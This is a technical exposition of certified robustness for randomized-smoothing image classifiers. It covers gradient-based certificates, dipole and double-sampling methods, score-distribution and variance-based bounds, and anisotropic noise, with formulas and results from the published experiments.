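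For a perturbation at an angle to the gradient, let z₁ be the noise coordinate along the perturbation and z₂ the coordinate along the part of the gradient perpendicular to it, both in units of σ. With r the length of the perturbation in the same units, the worst-case classifier returns the top class where

exp(r·z₁) ≤ a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b.

The constants a₁, a₂ and b make the classifier match p_A and the gradient. The boundary is now a curved surface. When the perturbation points directly against the gradient, it has no perpendicular part, so the z₂ term disappears and the region is a slab again.

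The minimum probability depends on p_A, the lengths of the gradient and the perturbation, and the angle between them. The region is therefore symmetric about the axis along the gradient. It extends furthest in the direction of the gradient, where the top class becomes more likely, and its extent never increases as the direction turns away from the gradient. The extent is smallest in the direction opposite the gradient, where it equals the L2 radius.

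The region is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In each worst case, the base classifier returns the top class on a convex set. After averaging over Gaussian noise, the probability of the top class at any point on a line segment is therefore at least the smaller of its values at the two ends. The minimum over all worst cases has the same property, so if two perturbations both keep the probability above one half, every perturbation on the segment between them does too.

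A longer gradient increases the volume of the region but reduces its L2 radius. At zero gradient the region is a ball, with a radius of 1.27 for σ = 1 and p_A = 0.8. As the gradient lengthens, the region extends further in the direction of the gradient, while its boundary in the opposite direction moves closer to x. At the longest possible gradient, the radius is back to 0.84, but the region is a half-space with infinite volume. Only one base classifier has this gradient (apart from differences of probability zero), the one that predicts the class on exactly that half-space, so the certificate gives the exact region. For linear two-class classifiers the gradient certificate is therefore exact in every direction, whereas the standard certificate covers only the ball that touches the boundary.

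The certified region always extends further than the standard ball in directions perpendicular to the gradient. The smoothed probability has zero slope in these directions, so the region extends at least as far as the zero-gradient radius in the table, whatever the gradient's norm. With p_A = 0.8 and σ = 1, it extends at least 1.27 in every perpendicular direction, compared with 0.84 for the standard ball.

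### Perturbations restricted in other ways

A larger region helps against an attacker who cannot move directly against the gradient. This is the case for several common restrictions.

The L1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. The perturbations with L1 norm up to R form a diamond-shaped body whose corners each change a single value by R. Because the certified region is convex, it contains the whole diamond if it contains the corners. The worst corner changes the input value with the largest gradient entry, in the direction that lowers the probability.

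In an image with thousands of values, the gradient rarely lies along one of them. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is almost perpendicular to each coordinate axis, with a cosine of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. At p_A = 0.8 and σ = 1, the standard certificate gives an L1 radius of 0.84, the same as its L2 radius. The gradient certificate gives an L1 radius of at least 1.26, whatever the length of the gradient. If the base classifier is a half-space, the L1 radius rises to about 47, while the L2 radius stays at 0.84. But if the gradient depends on a single input value, a corner of the L1 ball points directly against it, and the L1 radius is no larger than the L2 radius.

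The same reasoning applies to an attacker who may change only one color channel of an image, such as red. The fastest fall this attacker can cause depends on the part of the gradient in the red channel. If the gradient is spread evenly over all three channels, the length of this part is 1/√3, or about 58%, of the full gradient's length. For a half-space at p_A = 0.8 and σ = 1, the certified radius within the red channel is then 1.46 instead of 0.84. With an evenly spread gradient, the certified radius therefore grows less for one-channel perturbations than for L1 perturbations, but it can grow even when the radius for unrestricted L2 perturbations does not. In experiments by Mohapatra and colleagues, the certificate improved L1 and red-channel results significantly and general L2 results only marginally.

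A spread-out gradient is a disadvantage against L∞ perturbations. Each corner of the allowed set changes every value by the same amount, up or down. The attacker chooses the signs that oppose the gradient, so the worst corner lies close to the direction directly against it. If all gradient entries have the same size, the two directions coincide and the L∞ radius gains no more than the L2 radius does. If the entries vary like random draws from a normal distribution, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is about 0.80, and even the half-space gains only about 25%. The L∞ certificate also requires the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is much harder to estimate from samples than the gradient's length.

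## Estimating the gradient from samples, and the gains found

The gradient certificate needs an upper bound on G, the length of the gradient of the smoothed probability. Like the bound on p_A, it has to come from running the base classifier on noisy copies of the input. Levine and colleagues' theorem provides this upper bound by limiting how far the true value of G can exceed its estimate, although they mistakenly write at one point that a lower bound is enough.

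### Why back-propagation gives no bound

Neural-network software computes gradients by back-propagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. This cannot estimate the gradient of the smoothed probability when applied to f's class labels, which are all the standard procedure uses. A label is constant except at the decision boundary, where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Back-propagating at every noisy copy and averaging the results would therefore give zero, whatever the true gradient is.

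Using numerical class scores makes f differentiable but still gives no usable bound, as Levine and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose f's score rises from 0 to 1 within a thin layer. One component of its gradient might then equal 2N on a fraction 1/(2N) of the noisy copies and 0 on all others, so its average is 1. In about 61% of attempts, all N samples miss the layer and the estimate is zero.

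To exclude such cases, the number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to the steepest slope of f. Computing this slope for an unrestricted network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, and the available upper bounds are typically very large. A network built to have a small known slope already has its own certificate and does not need smoothing.

### Averaging noise vectors

The usable alternative is the label-based average mentioned earlier, an identity known as Stein's lemma:

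∇p_A(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

Here f is 1 for the top class and 0 for any other. If the errors lie mostly on one side of x, the noise vectors that preserve the top class on average point to the other side. Each term in the average is either a Gaussian vector or zero, so its spread has a known limit for every base classifier, which makes a statistical bound possible.

The gradient is hard to estimate in high dimensions. After n samples in d dimensions, the random errors in the coordinates combine into a vector of length about √(p_A·d/n)/σ. When p_A = 0.8, the true gradient cannot be longer than 0.28/σ. With 100,000 samples, the error is 0.16/σ on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it is 1.1/σ, about four times the longest possible gradient, so the estimate would be long even if the true gradient were zero.

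Mohapatra and colleagues note that the number of samples needed to estimate the whole vector grows linearly with d. They put it at 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and near a trillion for ImageNet. This would take about 17 days per CIFAR-10 image and more than 30 years per ImageNet image at the speeds Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019. The figures depend on the precision required. By the estimate above, 25 million samples, still 250 times the usual number, would reduce the typical error on CIFAR-10 to 0.01/σ, so Mohapatra and colleagues seem to require much higher precision.

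### Estimating only the length

The L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which is much cheaper to estimate than the whole vector. Squaring the length of the averaged vector would include the random error. Both 2020 papers avoid this by multiplying two independent estimates:

σ⁴G² = E[ε f(x + ε)] · E[ε′ f(x + ε′)] = E[(ε·ε′) f(x + ε) f(x + ε′)].

The noise vectors ε and ε′ are independent, so their random errors cancel on average instead of adding up.

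Levine and colleagues divide N samples into n = N/2 pairs, take the dot product within each pair and average the results. With probability at least 1 − η, the true σ⁴G² exceeds this average by no more than

4σ²√(d·ln(1/η)/n).

The dot product of a single pair varies by roughly σ²√d, and averaging n pairs divides this variation by √n. To keep the error constant, n has to grow in proportion to d.

Mohapatra and colleagues split the sample into two halves, average the weighted noise vectors within each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. This pairs every vector in one half with every vector in the other, which gives N²/4 pairs instead of N/2 without running the classifier again. The error is of the order of √d/N, so N only has to grow with √d.

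The estimator also subtracts ½ from each label before multiplying it by the noise vector. The noise has mean zero, so this doesn't change the expected value, but at p_A = 0.8 it reduces the variance of each coordinate from about 0.8σ² to 0.25σ². The resulting formula bounds σ²G, although the printed corollary states it as a bound on G. Anyone using a noise level other than 1 therefore has to divide the bound by σ².

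The table gives each formula's upper bound on the gradient's length when the measured dot product is exactly zero. The bounds are in units of 1/σ, and each may fail with probability 0.0005. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, and Levine and colleagues shrank the images to 7 by 7 pixels.

| Data | Dimensions | Samples | Bound from separate pairs | Bound from two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
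| 7×7 MNIST | 49 | 100,000 | 0.59 | – |
| 7×7 MNIST | 49 | 1 million | 0.33 | – |
| 7×7 MNIST | 49 | 10 million | 0.19 | – |
| 7×7 MNIST | 49 | 100 million | 0.10 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 200,000 | 1.4 | 0.042 |
| ImageNet | about 150,000 | 1.25 million | 2.3 | 0.039 |

(The theorem behind the last column requires about 130 dimensions at this failure probability, so it does not cover the small digits.)

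No smoothed classifier can have a gradient longer than 0.40/σ, so bounds of 1.4 and 2.3 rule nothing out. The bound of 0.042 is useful for some inputs. At p_A = 0.8 and σ = 1, it raises the certified radius from 0.84 to 1.18, close to the 1.27 for a gradient known to be zero. But the longest possible gradient shrinks as p_A rises, and above p_A = 0.983 it is shorter than 0.042/σ. With 200,000 samples, estimating the gradient therefore cannot increase the certified L2 radius of a CIFAR-10 image whose standard radius is above about 2.1σ.

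### What the other norms require

For perturbations limited in L1 norm, the certificate requires an upper bound on the largest gradient entry and a lower bound on the gradient's length. The largest entry is the steepest slope among 2d directions, one up and one down for each of the d input values. Bounding all of these slopes at once takes relatively few samples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d. On CIFAR-10 with 200,000 samples, the margin of error is about 0.01/σ.

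The L∞ certificate needs the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This sum depends on the steepest slope among 2^d directions, one for each way of assigning signs to the input values, and the number of samples must again grow linearly with d. By the formula of Mohapatra and colleagues, the margin on this slope is 0.11/σ with 200,000 CIFAR-10 samples, 0.026/σ with 4 million, and 0.32/σ on ImageNet with 1.25 million. They call this estimate impractical and normally divide the L2 radius by √d instead.

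For an attacker restricted to one color channel, the estimators apply to that channel's part of the noise vectors. On CIFAR-10, this reduces the number of dimensions from 3,072 to 1,024.

### Sharing the failure probability

The same noisy copies can be used to estimate both p_A and the gradient, so estimating the gradient needs no further runs of the classifier. But the total failure probability of 0.001 has to be split between the two bounds, and Levine and colleagues give half to each.

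If the gradient bound is too loose to exclude anything, the radius falls below the standard one. For example, if all 100,000 samples return the top class at σ = 0.25, the standard radius is 0.953, and halving the allowed failure probability reduces it to 0.947. Computing both radii and reporting the larger one would not avoid this loss, because the combined failure probability could then exceed 0.001. Leaving most of the 0.001 to the estimate of p_A would help somewhat, because the gradient bound depends only logarithmically on its failure probability.

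### What the 2020 experiments found

Levine and colleagues tested the gradient certificate on 1,000 of the shrunken MNIST digits, because their estimator scales too poorly for ordinary images. They gave the gradient and standard certificates the same number of samples per image, from 100,000 to 100 million. The radius increased significantly only with 10 million samples or more. This agrees with the table, where 10 million is the first sample count at which the bound falls below 0.28/σ, the longest possible gradient at p_A = 0.8.

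Reducing the digits further, to their ten principal components (the ten directions in which the images vary most), gave a marginal gain at one million samples. The effect was weaker at σ = 0.12 than at higher noise levels, because lower noise leaves more inputs with a high p_A. Most of the benefit was for images with small certified radii. Where the radius was large, the extra estimation error could reduce it, typically by less than 1%.

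Mohapatra and colleagues' better estimator let them work with full-sized images. They compared the two certificates on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, with equal numbers of samples. They used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, which would take about 23 minutes per image at the 2019 speeds.

On both data sets, the gains were marginal for L2 perturbations and significant for L1 and red-channel perturbations. For L∞, Mohapatra and colleagues used 4 million samples on CIFAR-10 and found a small improvement. Their L1 results were still below those of classifiers smoothed with uniform noise, but uniform noise gives poor L2 radii. They therefore claim the best joint performance across several kinds of perturbation rather than the best result for L1.

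On ImageNet, most of the improvement at each noise level came at small radii. Mohapatra and colleagues suspected that imprecise estimates were one cause. They kept the values measured with 1.25 million samples and recalculated the L1 certificates with the narrower margins that up to 6.4 million samples would give. The gains then extended to larger radii, though not to the largest. These gains are projections, since new samples would also have changed the measured values.

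In 2022, Li and colleagues, who propose a competing certificate, judged the improvements in the published L2 curves to be small, especially on ImageNet. The case for measuring the gradient therefore depends on the results for L1 and single-channel perturbations.

### Regression and higher derivatives

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) applies the gradient idea to models that predict a number instead of a class. These predictions have no fixed range, so the paper uses the variance of the output under the noise together with the gradient from Stein's lemma. The gradient is again an average of noise vectors, now weighted by the model's output, so estimating all of it still takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

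Second derivatives also have a formula that needs only the base classifier's outputs. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, equals

∇²p_A(x) = E[f(x + ε)(εεᵀ − σ²I)] / σ⁴,

where I is the identity matrix. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for an optimization method that uses only function values. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses the formula to limit curvature without measuring it. If the output lies between 0 and C, the second derivative in any direction is at most about 0.97·C/σ². The limit holds for every such function, so it cannot exclude any candidate for the worst case. A certificate would have to measure the Hessian of the particular classifier.

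The Hessian estimate is much noisier than the gradient estimate. For CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.8, the random error after 100,000 samples has an overall size (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of about 8.7/σ². The overall size of the true Hessian is at most about 0.57/σ², so the error is about 15 times the largest possible signal. The dot product of two independent averages could again estimate the overall size alone, but the number of samples needed would grow with d instead of √d.

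Even an exact Hessian would make the certificate harder to compute. By the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst-case classifier would return the top class where an exponential function lies below a quadratic one. The gradient certificate involves only two noise coordinates for each perturbation, but a Hessian can have different curvature in every direction, so the calculation generally wouldn't reduce to two coordinates. The proof that the certified region is convex also fails, because an exponential minus a quadratic need not be convex. Without that proof, checking the corners of the L1 ball would not be enough to certify the whole ball.

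## Certificates from paired samples, a second noise distribution and score distributions

The worst case for the standard certificate is a base classifier that is right on a half-space and wrong everywhere else. If x lies in that half-space, the classifier cannot be wrong at both x + ε and x − ε, because it would then also be wrong at their midpoint, x. Finding noise vectors that cause an error in both directions therefore rules out this worst case, and counting them is much easier in high dimensions than estimating a gradient.

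### Opposite pairs of noise vectors

Levine and colleagues build a certificate on this idea and call it Gaussian dipole smoothing. For each noise vector ε they run the base classifier on both x + ε and x − ε, and they estimate two quantities:

C^S = E[f(x + ε) · f(x − ε)]

C^N = E[f(x + ε) · (1 − f(x − ε))]

As before, f is 1 for the top class and 0 for any other. C^S is the probability that both copies receive the top class. C^N is the probability that x + ε receives it and x − ε does not. The two add up to p_A. After a perturbation δ, the top-class probability is at least

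Φ(Φ⁻¹(C^N) − ‖δ‖/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C^S)/2) − ‖δ‖/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C^S)/2) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The proof splits the correct answers into paired ones, whose opposite is also correct, and unpaired ones, then finds the worst arrangement of each group. The paired answers form a slab centered on x, which gives the last two terms. The unpaired answers fill a half-space behind x, which gives the first term. A single base classifier can have both arrangements, so the bound is tight given C^S and C^N.

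The table applies the bound at σ = 1 and p_A = 0.8, where errors have probability 0.2.

| Share of errors whose opposite is also an error | C^S | C^N | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 20% (errors at ε and −ε independent) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| All | 0.80 | 0 | 1.27 |

In the first row, the first and third terms of the bound cancel, leaving the standard certificate. In the last row, the first term vanishes and the worst case is the symmetric slab from the gradient certificate with zero gradient. Dipole smoothing therefore has the same upper limit as the gradient certificate. The base classifier in the earlier example, which is right only inside a ball around x, errs only in opposite pairs, so dipole smoothing also certifies a radius of 1.27 for it, far below its true radius.

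Between these extremes, either certificate can be larger. Suppose the errors fill three narrow wedges that point away from x at equal angles in a plane. The gradient certificate gives 1.27 because the gradient is zero, while dipole smoothing gives 0.84 because no wedge lies opposite another. For the worst-case classifier in the third row of the table, dipole smoothing gives 1.01 and the gradient certificate gives 0.96.

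An advantage of dipole smoothing is that the number of samples it needs does not depend on the input dimension, because C^S and C^N are ordinary probabilities. However, it uses two evaluations for each pair and divides the failure probability between two bounds. With 100,000 evaluations at p_A = 0.8 and independent errors, sampling error lowers the standard radius to about 0.83 and the dipole radius to about 0.88, so most of the gain remains.

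If every answer is correct, dipole smoothing does slightly worse than standard smoothing. There are half as many pairs as samples, which doubles the upper bound on the error probability, but the worst case places half of the errors behind x, and the two effects cancel. The remaining loss comes from splitting the failure probability, as with the gradient certificate.

Levine and colleagues compared dipole and standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same number of evaluations for both methods. They tested 500 images from each data set with 100,000 evaluations and 100 images with a million. At σ = 0.25, dipole smoothing gave modest improvements on both data sets, mainly with a million evaluations. On CIFAR-10, it also seemed to help with 100,000 evaluations at every noise level of 0.25 or higher. As with the gradient certificate, the improvements were mostly for images with small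 certified radii.

Dipole smoothing appeared to do worse on ImageNet only at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 evaluations, and Levine and colleagues attribute this to rounding. Their code stores three significant digits, so for images with unanimous samples it recorded a drop in certified radius from 1.91 to 1.89, just over 1%, when the actual drop is about 0.6%. In their abstract, they describe the improvements on these data sets as marginal. But unlike the gradient certificate, dipole smoothing improved L2 certificates somewhat on full-sized images at the usual number of evaluations.

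### A second noise distribution

Dipole smoothing records whether errors lie on opposite sides of x, but not how far away they are. Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing, by Li and colleagues, measures distance by sampling from a second noise distribution. The first distribution, P, defines the smoothed classifier, and the second, Q, serves only to collect information about the base classifier. The method measures the top-class probability under each distribution, P_A and Q_A.

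For each perturbation δ, the certificate solves

minimize E_P[f(x + δ + ε)] subject to E_P[f(x + ε)] = P_A and E_Q[f(x + ε)] = Q_A.

This is the general worst-case problem with two constraints. If p and q are the two noise densities, the worst-case classifier returns the top class for those noise vectors z that satisfy

p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z).

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ are the variables of the dual problem, a maximization whose solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Li and colleagues prove that this bound equals the minimum. The perturbation is safe if the minimum exceeds one half.

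The simplest choice of Q is P truncated to the ball of radius T around x. If the ball has probability m under P, then q equals p/m inside it and zero outside. Knowing P_A and Q_A is equivalent to knowing how often the base classifier is right inside the ball and how often it is right outside. The rule above becomes two thresholds on the likelihood ratio p(z − δ)/p(z), one for each region.

With ordinary Gaussian noise at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, p_A = 0.8 and a ball that contains half of the noise, the certified radius rises from 0.84 to about 2.0 if the base classifier is always right inside the ball. All the errors then lie outside it. The worst case can still put them all in the direction of the attack, but only among the longer noise vectors. With 50,000 samples from each distribution and no errors observed inside the ball, the radius is about 1.8, because the samples can't rule out a small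 error rate there.

### Solving the two-constraint problem

The computation is practical because both distributions are spherically symmetric. For L2 perturbations, only the length of δ matters, and each probability in the dual reduces to an integral over a single variable related to the length of the noise vector. A program finds the threshold inside the ball by binary search, using Q_A. It then finds the threshold outside the ball from P_A − mQ_A, the probability that the noise falls outside the ball and the answer is right. An outer binary search finds the largest radius that passes the test.

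Sampling gives intervals for P_A and Q_A, and the certificate must hold for every pair of values in them. Li and colleagues show that the minimum is a convex function of the two probabilities, and use this to find the worst pair without checking them all. They also allow for numerical error by rounding each intermediate result in the direction that lowers the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, the extra computation took 4.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 3.2 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with about 200 seconds for sampling on ImageNet.

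### Radii that grow with the dimension

The theorem about large radii assumes what Li and colleagues call the concentration property. This property requires the base classifier to return the correct class everywhere, except on a set of probability zero, in the ball around x that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, such as half. For sufficiently large dimension d, the certified L2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. If ImageNet's dimension is large enough for the theorem, this gives almost 8σ, about twice the largest radius the standard certificate can give with 100,000 samples. For CIFAR-10 the same formula gives only 1.1σ.

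The theorem also requires a different smoothing distribution. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length. On ImageNet, their squared length has a standard deviation of only about 0.4%, so a fairly small shift moves most of them out of the ball. A base classifier that is correct everywhere inside the ball and nowhere outside it has the concentration property, but its true radius under Gaussian noise grows only with the fourth root of d. No certificate can therefore guarantee a radius that grows in proportion to √d, and Li and colleagues prove this limit formally.

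They therefore smooth with a generalized Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), with σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)).

The average squared length is still dσ², but when k is close to d/2 the individual lengths vary widely. With the setting used for ImageNet, d/2 − k = 4, the squared length varies by 50%. Many noise vectors then lie deep inside the ball, and moving them out takes a shift comparable to the ball's radius.

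Taken literally, the concentration property cannot hold for a useful image classifier at these noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the ball that contains half of the Gaussian noise on ImageNet has a radius of about 194. Two photographs are usually closer than this, because their pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, usually differ by less than 0.5 in root mean square. The ball around an image therefore contains photographs of other classes. If the classifier recognizes these photographs and slightly altered versions of them, it predicts a class other than the original image's with positive probability inside the ball.

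These errors may still be so rare that sampling never finds them. Li and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on 100 images with noise vectors of different lengths and concluded that the property may hold for a significant portion of inputs. Their result supports an approximate version of the property. The property was less pronounced on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a second noise distribution with lower variance worked better than a truncated one.

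The loss from the approximation depends on how rare the errors are. In one simulation, the error probability inside the ball falls with dimension as exp(−d^a), with a between 0.1 and 0.5, and the certified radius grows roughly as d^(0.85a). (Li and colleagues give this expression as the probability of a correct answer, but the growing radii make sense only if it is the error probability.) No feasible sample can confirm an error rate that low. When the simulation uses the bound that a realistic number of unanimous samples can support, sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth, although the radius stays above the standard one.

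### Gains from double sampling

In the main experiments, each method used 100,000 samples per image, which double sampling divided equally between P and Q. Both methods certified the same networks, which were trained and smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at the best of three noise levels for each radius. The standard certificate is listed first and double sampling second. Consistency training also encourages the network to give similar answers on different noisy copies of an image.

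| Data | Training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise only | 96.9 / 97.0 | 88.4 / 89.8 | 25.5 / 34.1 | 0.9 / 1.2 |
| MNIST | Consistency | 97.5 / 97.5 | 92.3 / 93.5 | 35.6 / 41.9 | 1.9 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 41.3 / 42.7 | 18.9 / 20.6 | 4.1 / 6.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 50.9 / 52.5 | 32.3 / 35.2 | 13.8 / 15.3 | 5.1 / 6.5 |
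| ImageNet | Noise only | 47.0 / 48.4 | 33.2 / 35.3 | 13.7 / 18.7 | 3.6 / 5.7 |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 49.8 / 52.4 | 36.8 / 39.3 | 19.1 / 22.6 | 8.5 / 10.4 |

Li and colleagues summarize the average improvement as 6 to 9 percentage points on MNIST, 2 to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 5 on ImageNet. These figures are somewhat high. For the networks trained with noise only, the improvement averages 3.4 points on MNIST, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet over all twelve reported radii.

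The comparison shows that the second measurement helps when the noise distribution is fixed, but not that double sampling gives the largest radii overall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, strong training and the standard certificate together reach similar or slightly higher certified accuracy. So far, the gain from the better certificate roughly offsets the loss from using the generalized Gaussian. They saw larger gains, around a factor of two in radius, for networks trained with ordinary Gaussian noise but smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise. Training with the generalized Gaussian raised certified accuracy but helped the standard certificate more, so they suggest designing training methods for double sampling.

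### The distribution of scores

The measurements so far use only labels, whereas *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* uses the numerical scores that a network assigns to the classes. Its smoothed classifier averages these scores over the noise and returns the class with the highest average, so it can return a different class from the usual vote. It aims to certify confidence by finding a radius within which the average score stays above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, the certificate also guarantees the predicted class, because the scores sum to one.

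The certificate divides the score range at levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n. Let q_j be the probability that the top class scores at least s_j on a noisy copy, and set s₀ = 0. After a perturbation δ, the average score is at least the sum over all levels of

(s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_j) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Each term is the standard certificate for the yes-or-no question of whether the score reaches s_j. In the worst case, the score falls in steps along the direction of the attack. A single classifier can produce all these steps, so the bound is tight given the measured probabilities.

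Suppose σ = 1 and the correct class scores 0.95 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.2 on the rest. The average score of 0.8 alone certifies a radius of 0.84. Using the full distribution, which shows that the score never falls below 0.2, raises the radius to 1.09. This increase would remain with unlimited samples, so it is a gain in the true certificate.

Estimating the probabilities q_j from samples reduces the gain, because they all need bounds at once. The paper uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds a whole distribution function with one margin. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, the margin is about 0.006, which lowers the radius in the example to about 1.02. This is still well above the 0.83 from counting labels.

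The margin is the same at every level, which reduces the certified radius substantially when a probability is close to 1. If the score is 0.55 on every noisy copy, the exact certificate is infinite, but 100,000 samples certify only about 1.2σ. The average alone would give 0.11σ, while counting labels gives 3.8σ because the network assigns every copy to the top class. Score distributions give larger radii than labels when the network's mistakes are mild, and smaller ones when its correct answers are barely correct.

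The paper's experiments do not show which case is more common. With the networks of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the score distribution gave significantly higher certified accuracy than a baseline that uses only the average score. The paper reports no comparison with the standard label certificate in this test. It also found that the standard radius has little relation to the network's confidence, so the two certificates provide different information.

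A variant uses the margin, which is the predicted class's score on a noisy copy minus the highest score of any other class on that copy. If the average margin is positive, the predicted class has the highest average score, even if that score is below one half. Requiring a positive average margin gave slightly better certified accuracy than requiring an average score above one half.

### What a variance estimate can improve

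Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use the variance of the scores to narrow the confidence interval around their average. Labels have the largest variance possible for a given mean, since they take only the values 0 and 1. Scores can vary much less, and the empirical Bernstein inequality takes advantage of this. With n samples and sample variance S, the true average is below the estimate by at most

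√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

except with probability α.

For an average of 0.8, 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson bound on labels is about 0.0039 below the estimate. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the Bernstein bound is 0.0014 below it. At σ = 1, the Bernstein bound raises the radius from 0.828 to 0.837, while the exact average would give 0.842. When the average is 0.99, removing all sampling error would add only about 0.035σ to the radius.

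For unanimous samples the Bernstein bound is worse, because its second term remains when the variance is zero. It limits the radius to about 3.6σ, compared with 3.8σ for Clopper–Pearson. The narrower interval therefore cannot explain large improvements at this sample size, since it only brings the computed radius closer to the exact one. Using the variance as a constraint in the worst-case problem could increase the exact radius, because a low variance excludes the half-space classifier, whose scores are only 0 and 1.

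Delattre and colleagues also enlarge the exact certificate, but only for networks whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate L. The score of the smoothed classifier then changes at a rate of at most

L · erf(r/(2√2·Lσ)),

where r is the total of all class scores, normally 1, and erf is the error function. This is below both L and the limit that smoothing alone imposes, r/(σ√(2π)). When those two limits are equal, the combined limit is 21% lower than either, and the certified radius is about 26% larger.

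They tested the corresponding bound for all scores together on a small CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 5. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 27% with the network's own limit, 28% with smoothing and 39% with the combined bound. This is a large gain for this network, but Cohen and colleagues had already certified 61% at that radius with an unrestricted network.

### Choosing the score function for each input

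For ordinary networks, Delattre and colleagues propose a procedure that also changes how raw outputs become scores. A temperature parameter controls how strongly the scores favor the leading class. At a very low temperature, the scores turn into labels, with a large margin but high variance. Higher temperatures reduce both. The procedure tries three score functions and 50 temperatures on a small first sample and selects the combination with the largest certified radius. It then computes the certificate from a fresh sample so that the selection does not bias the estimate.

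The baseline was a system by Carlini and colleagues that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples and the best of three noise levels, certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1. On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, it rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1 but stayed at 36.0% at radius 1.5. The narrower interval can add only a little, so most of the improvement probably comes from the different score function, which changes the smoothed classifier itself.

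The certificate proves that the prediction stays the same for a fixed score function. But the deployed procedure repeats the selection for every input, so it may choose another score function at x + δ, and two score functions can predict different classes. Suppose class A scores 0.6 and class B 0.4 on 55% of the noisy copies, and B scores 1 on the rest. A wins the vote, but B has the higher average score. Without further proof, the certificate therefore doesn't cover the procedure as a whole. Sun and colleagues face the same problem when they choose the noise level for each input, and their guarantee holds only within the distance where the chosen level provably stays constant.

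### The runner-up and its confidence bound

Delattre and colleagues compute the radius from the two highest average scores instead of replacing the second with one minus the first. Cohen and colleagues had found this substitution reasonable for their networks. For the diffusion-based system, Delattre and colleagues find that it reduces the radius more as the noise grows, because the remaining probability spreads over many classes. In their ImageNet comparison, the two formulas agree at σ = 0.25, but only the one with the runner-up gives a positive radius at σ = 0.6. The printed radii cannot be right, because they include 5.89 at σ = 0.25, where 10,000 samples cannot certify more than about 0.8.

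Measuring the runner-up class's probability improves the true certificate because it rules out classifiers that p_A alone allows. It also requires more confidence bounds, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* warns that these need extra care because the quantities involved are interdependent. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) handles this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability among the bounds. It uses Clopper–Pearson bounds for label counts and variance-based bounds for continuous scores.

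The correction reduces the certified radius only slightly, even with many classes. Dividing a failure probability of 0.001 equally among ImageNet's 1,000 classes lowers the cap on the radius for 100,000 unanimous samples from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The reduction is smaller for less stable images.

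## Noise that differs by direction and ellipsoidal certified regions

Changing the shape of the noise can also enlarge the certified region, without measuring more about the base classifier. Anisotropic noise has a different spread in different directions, so it might disturb the edges of an image more than the center. If every input receives noise of the same shape, the guarantee follows from the standard certificate by a short proof.

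### From a ball to an ellipsoid

A covariance matrix Σ describes Gaussian noise with unequal spreads. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the noise in each input value, and its other entries describe how the noise in each pair of input values varies together. If the noise is independent across input values, with standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_d, then Σ has σ₁², …, σ_d² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

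The proof rescales the input so that the noise becomes round. Let A be the symmetric square root of Σ, so that AA = Σ. Then the noise is ε = Aη, where η is round Gaussian noise with σ = 1. Now define a new base classifier f̃(u) = f(Au), which scales its input back before running f. At the rescaled input u = A⁻¹x,

f̃(u + η) = f(Au + Aη) = f(x + ε),

so f̃ returns the top class with the same probability p_A as f. The standard certificate holds for every base classifier, including f̃, and it covers all shifts of u shorter than Φ⁻¹(p_A). A perturbation δ of the original input shifts u by A⁻¹δ, which has length √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The prediction at x therefore stays the same for every δ with

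√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

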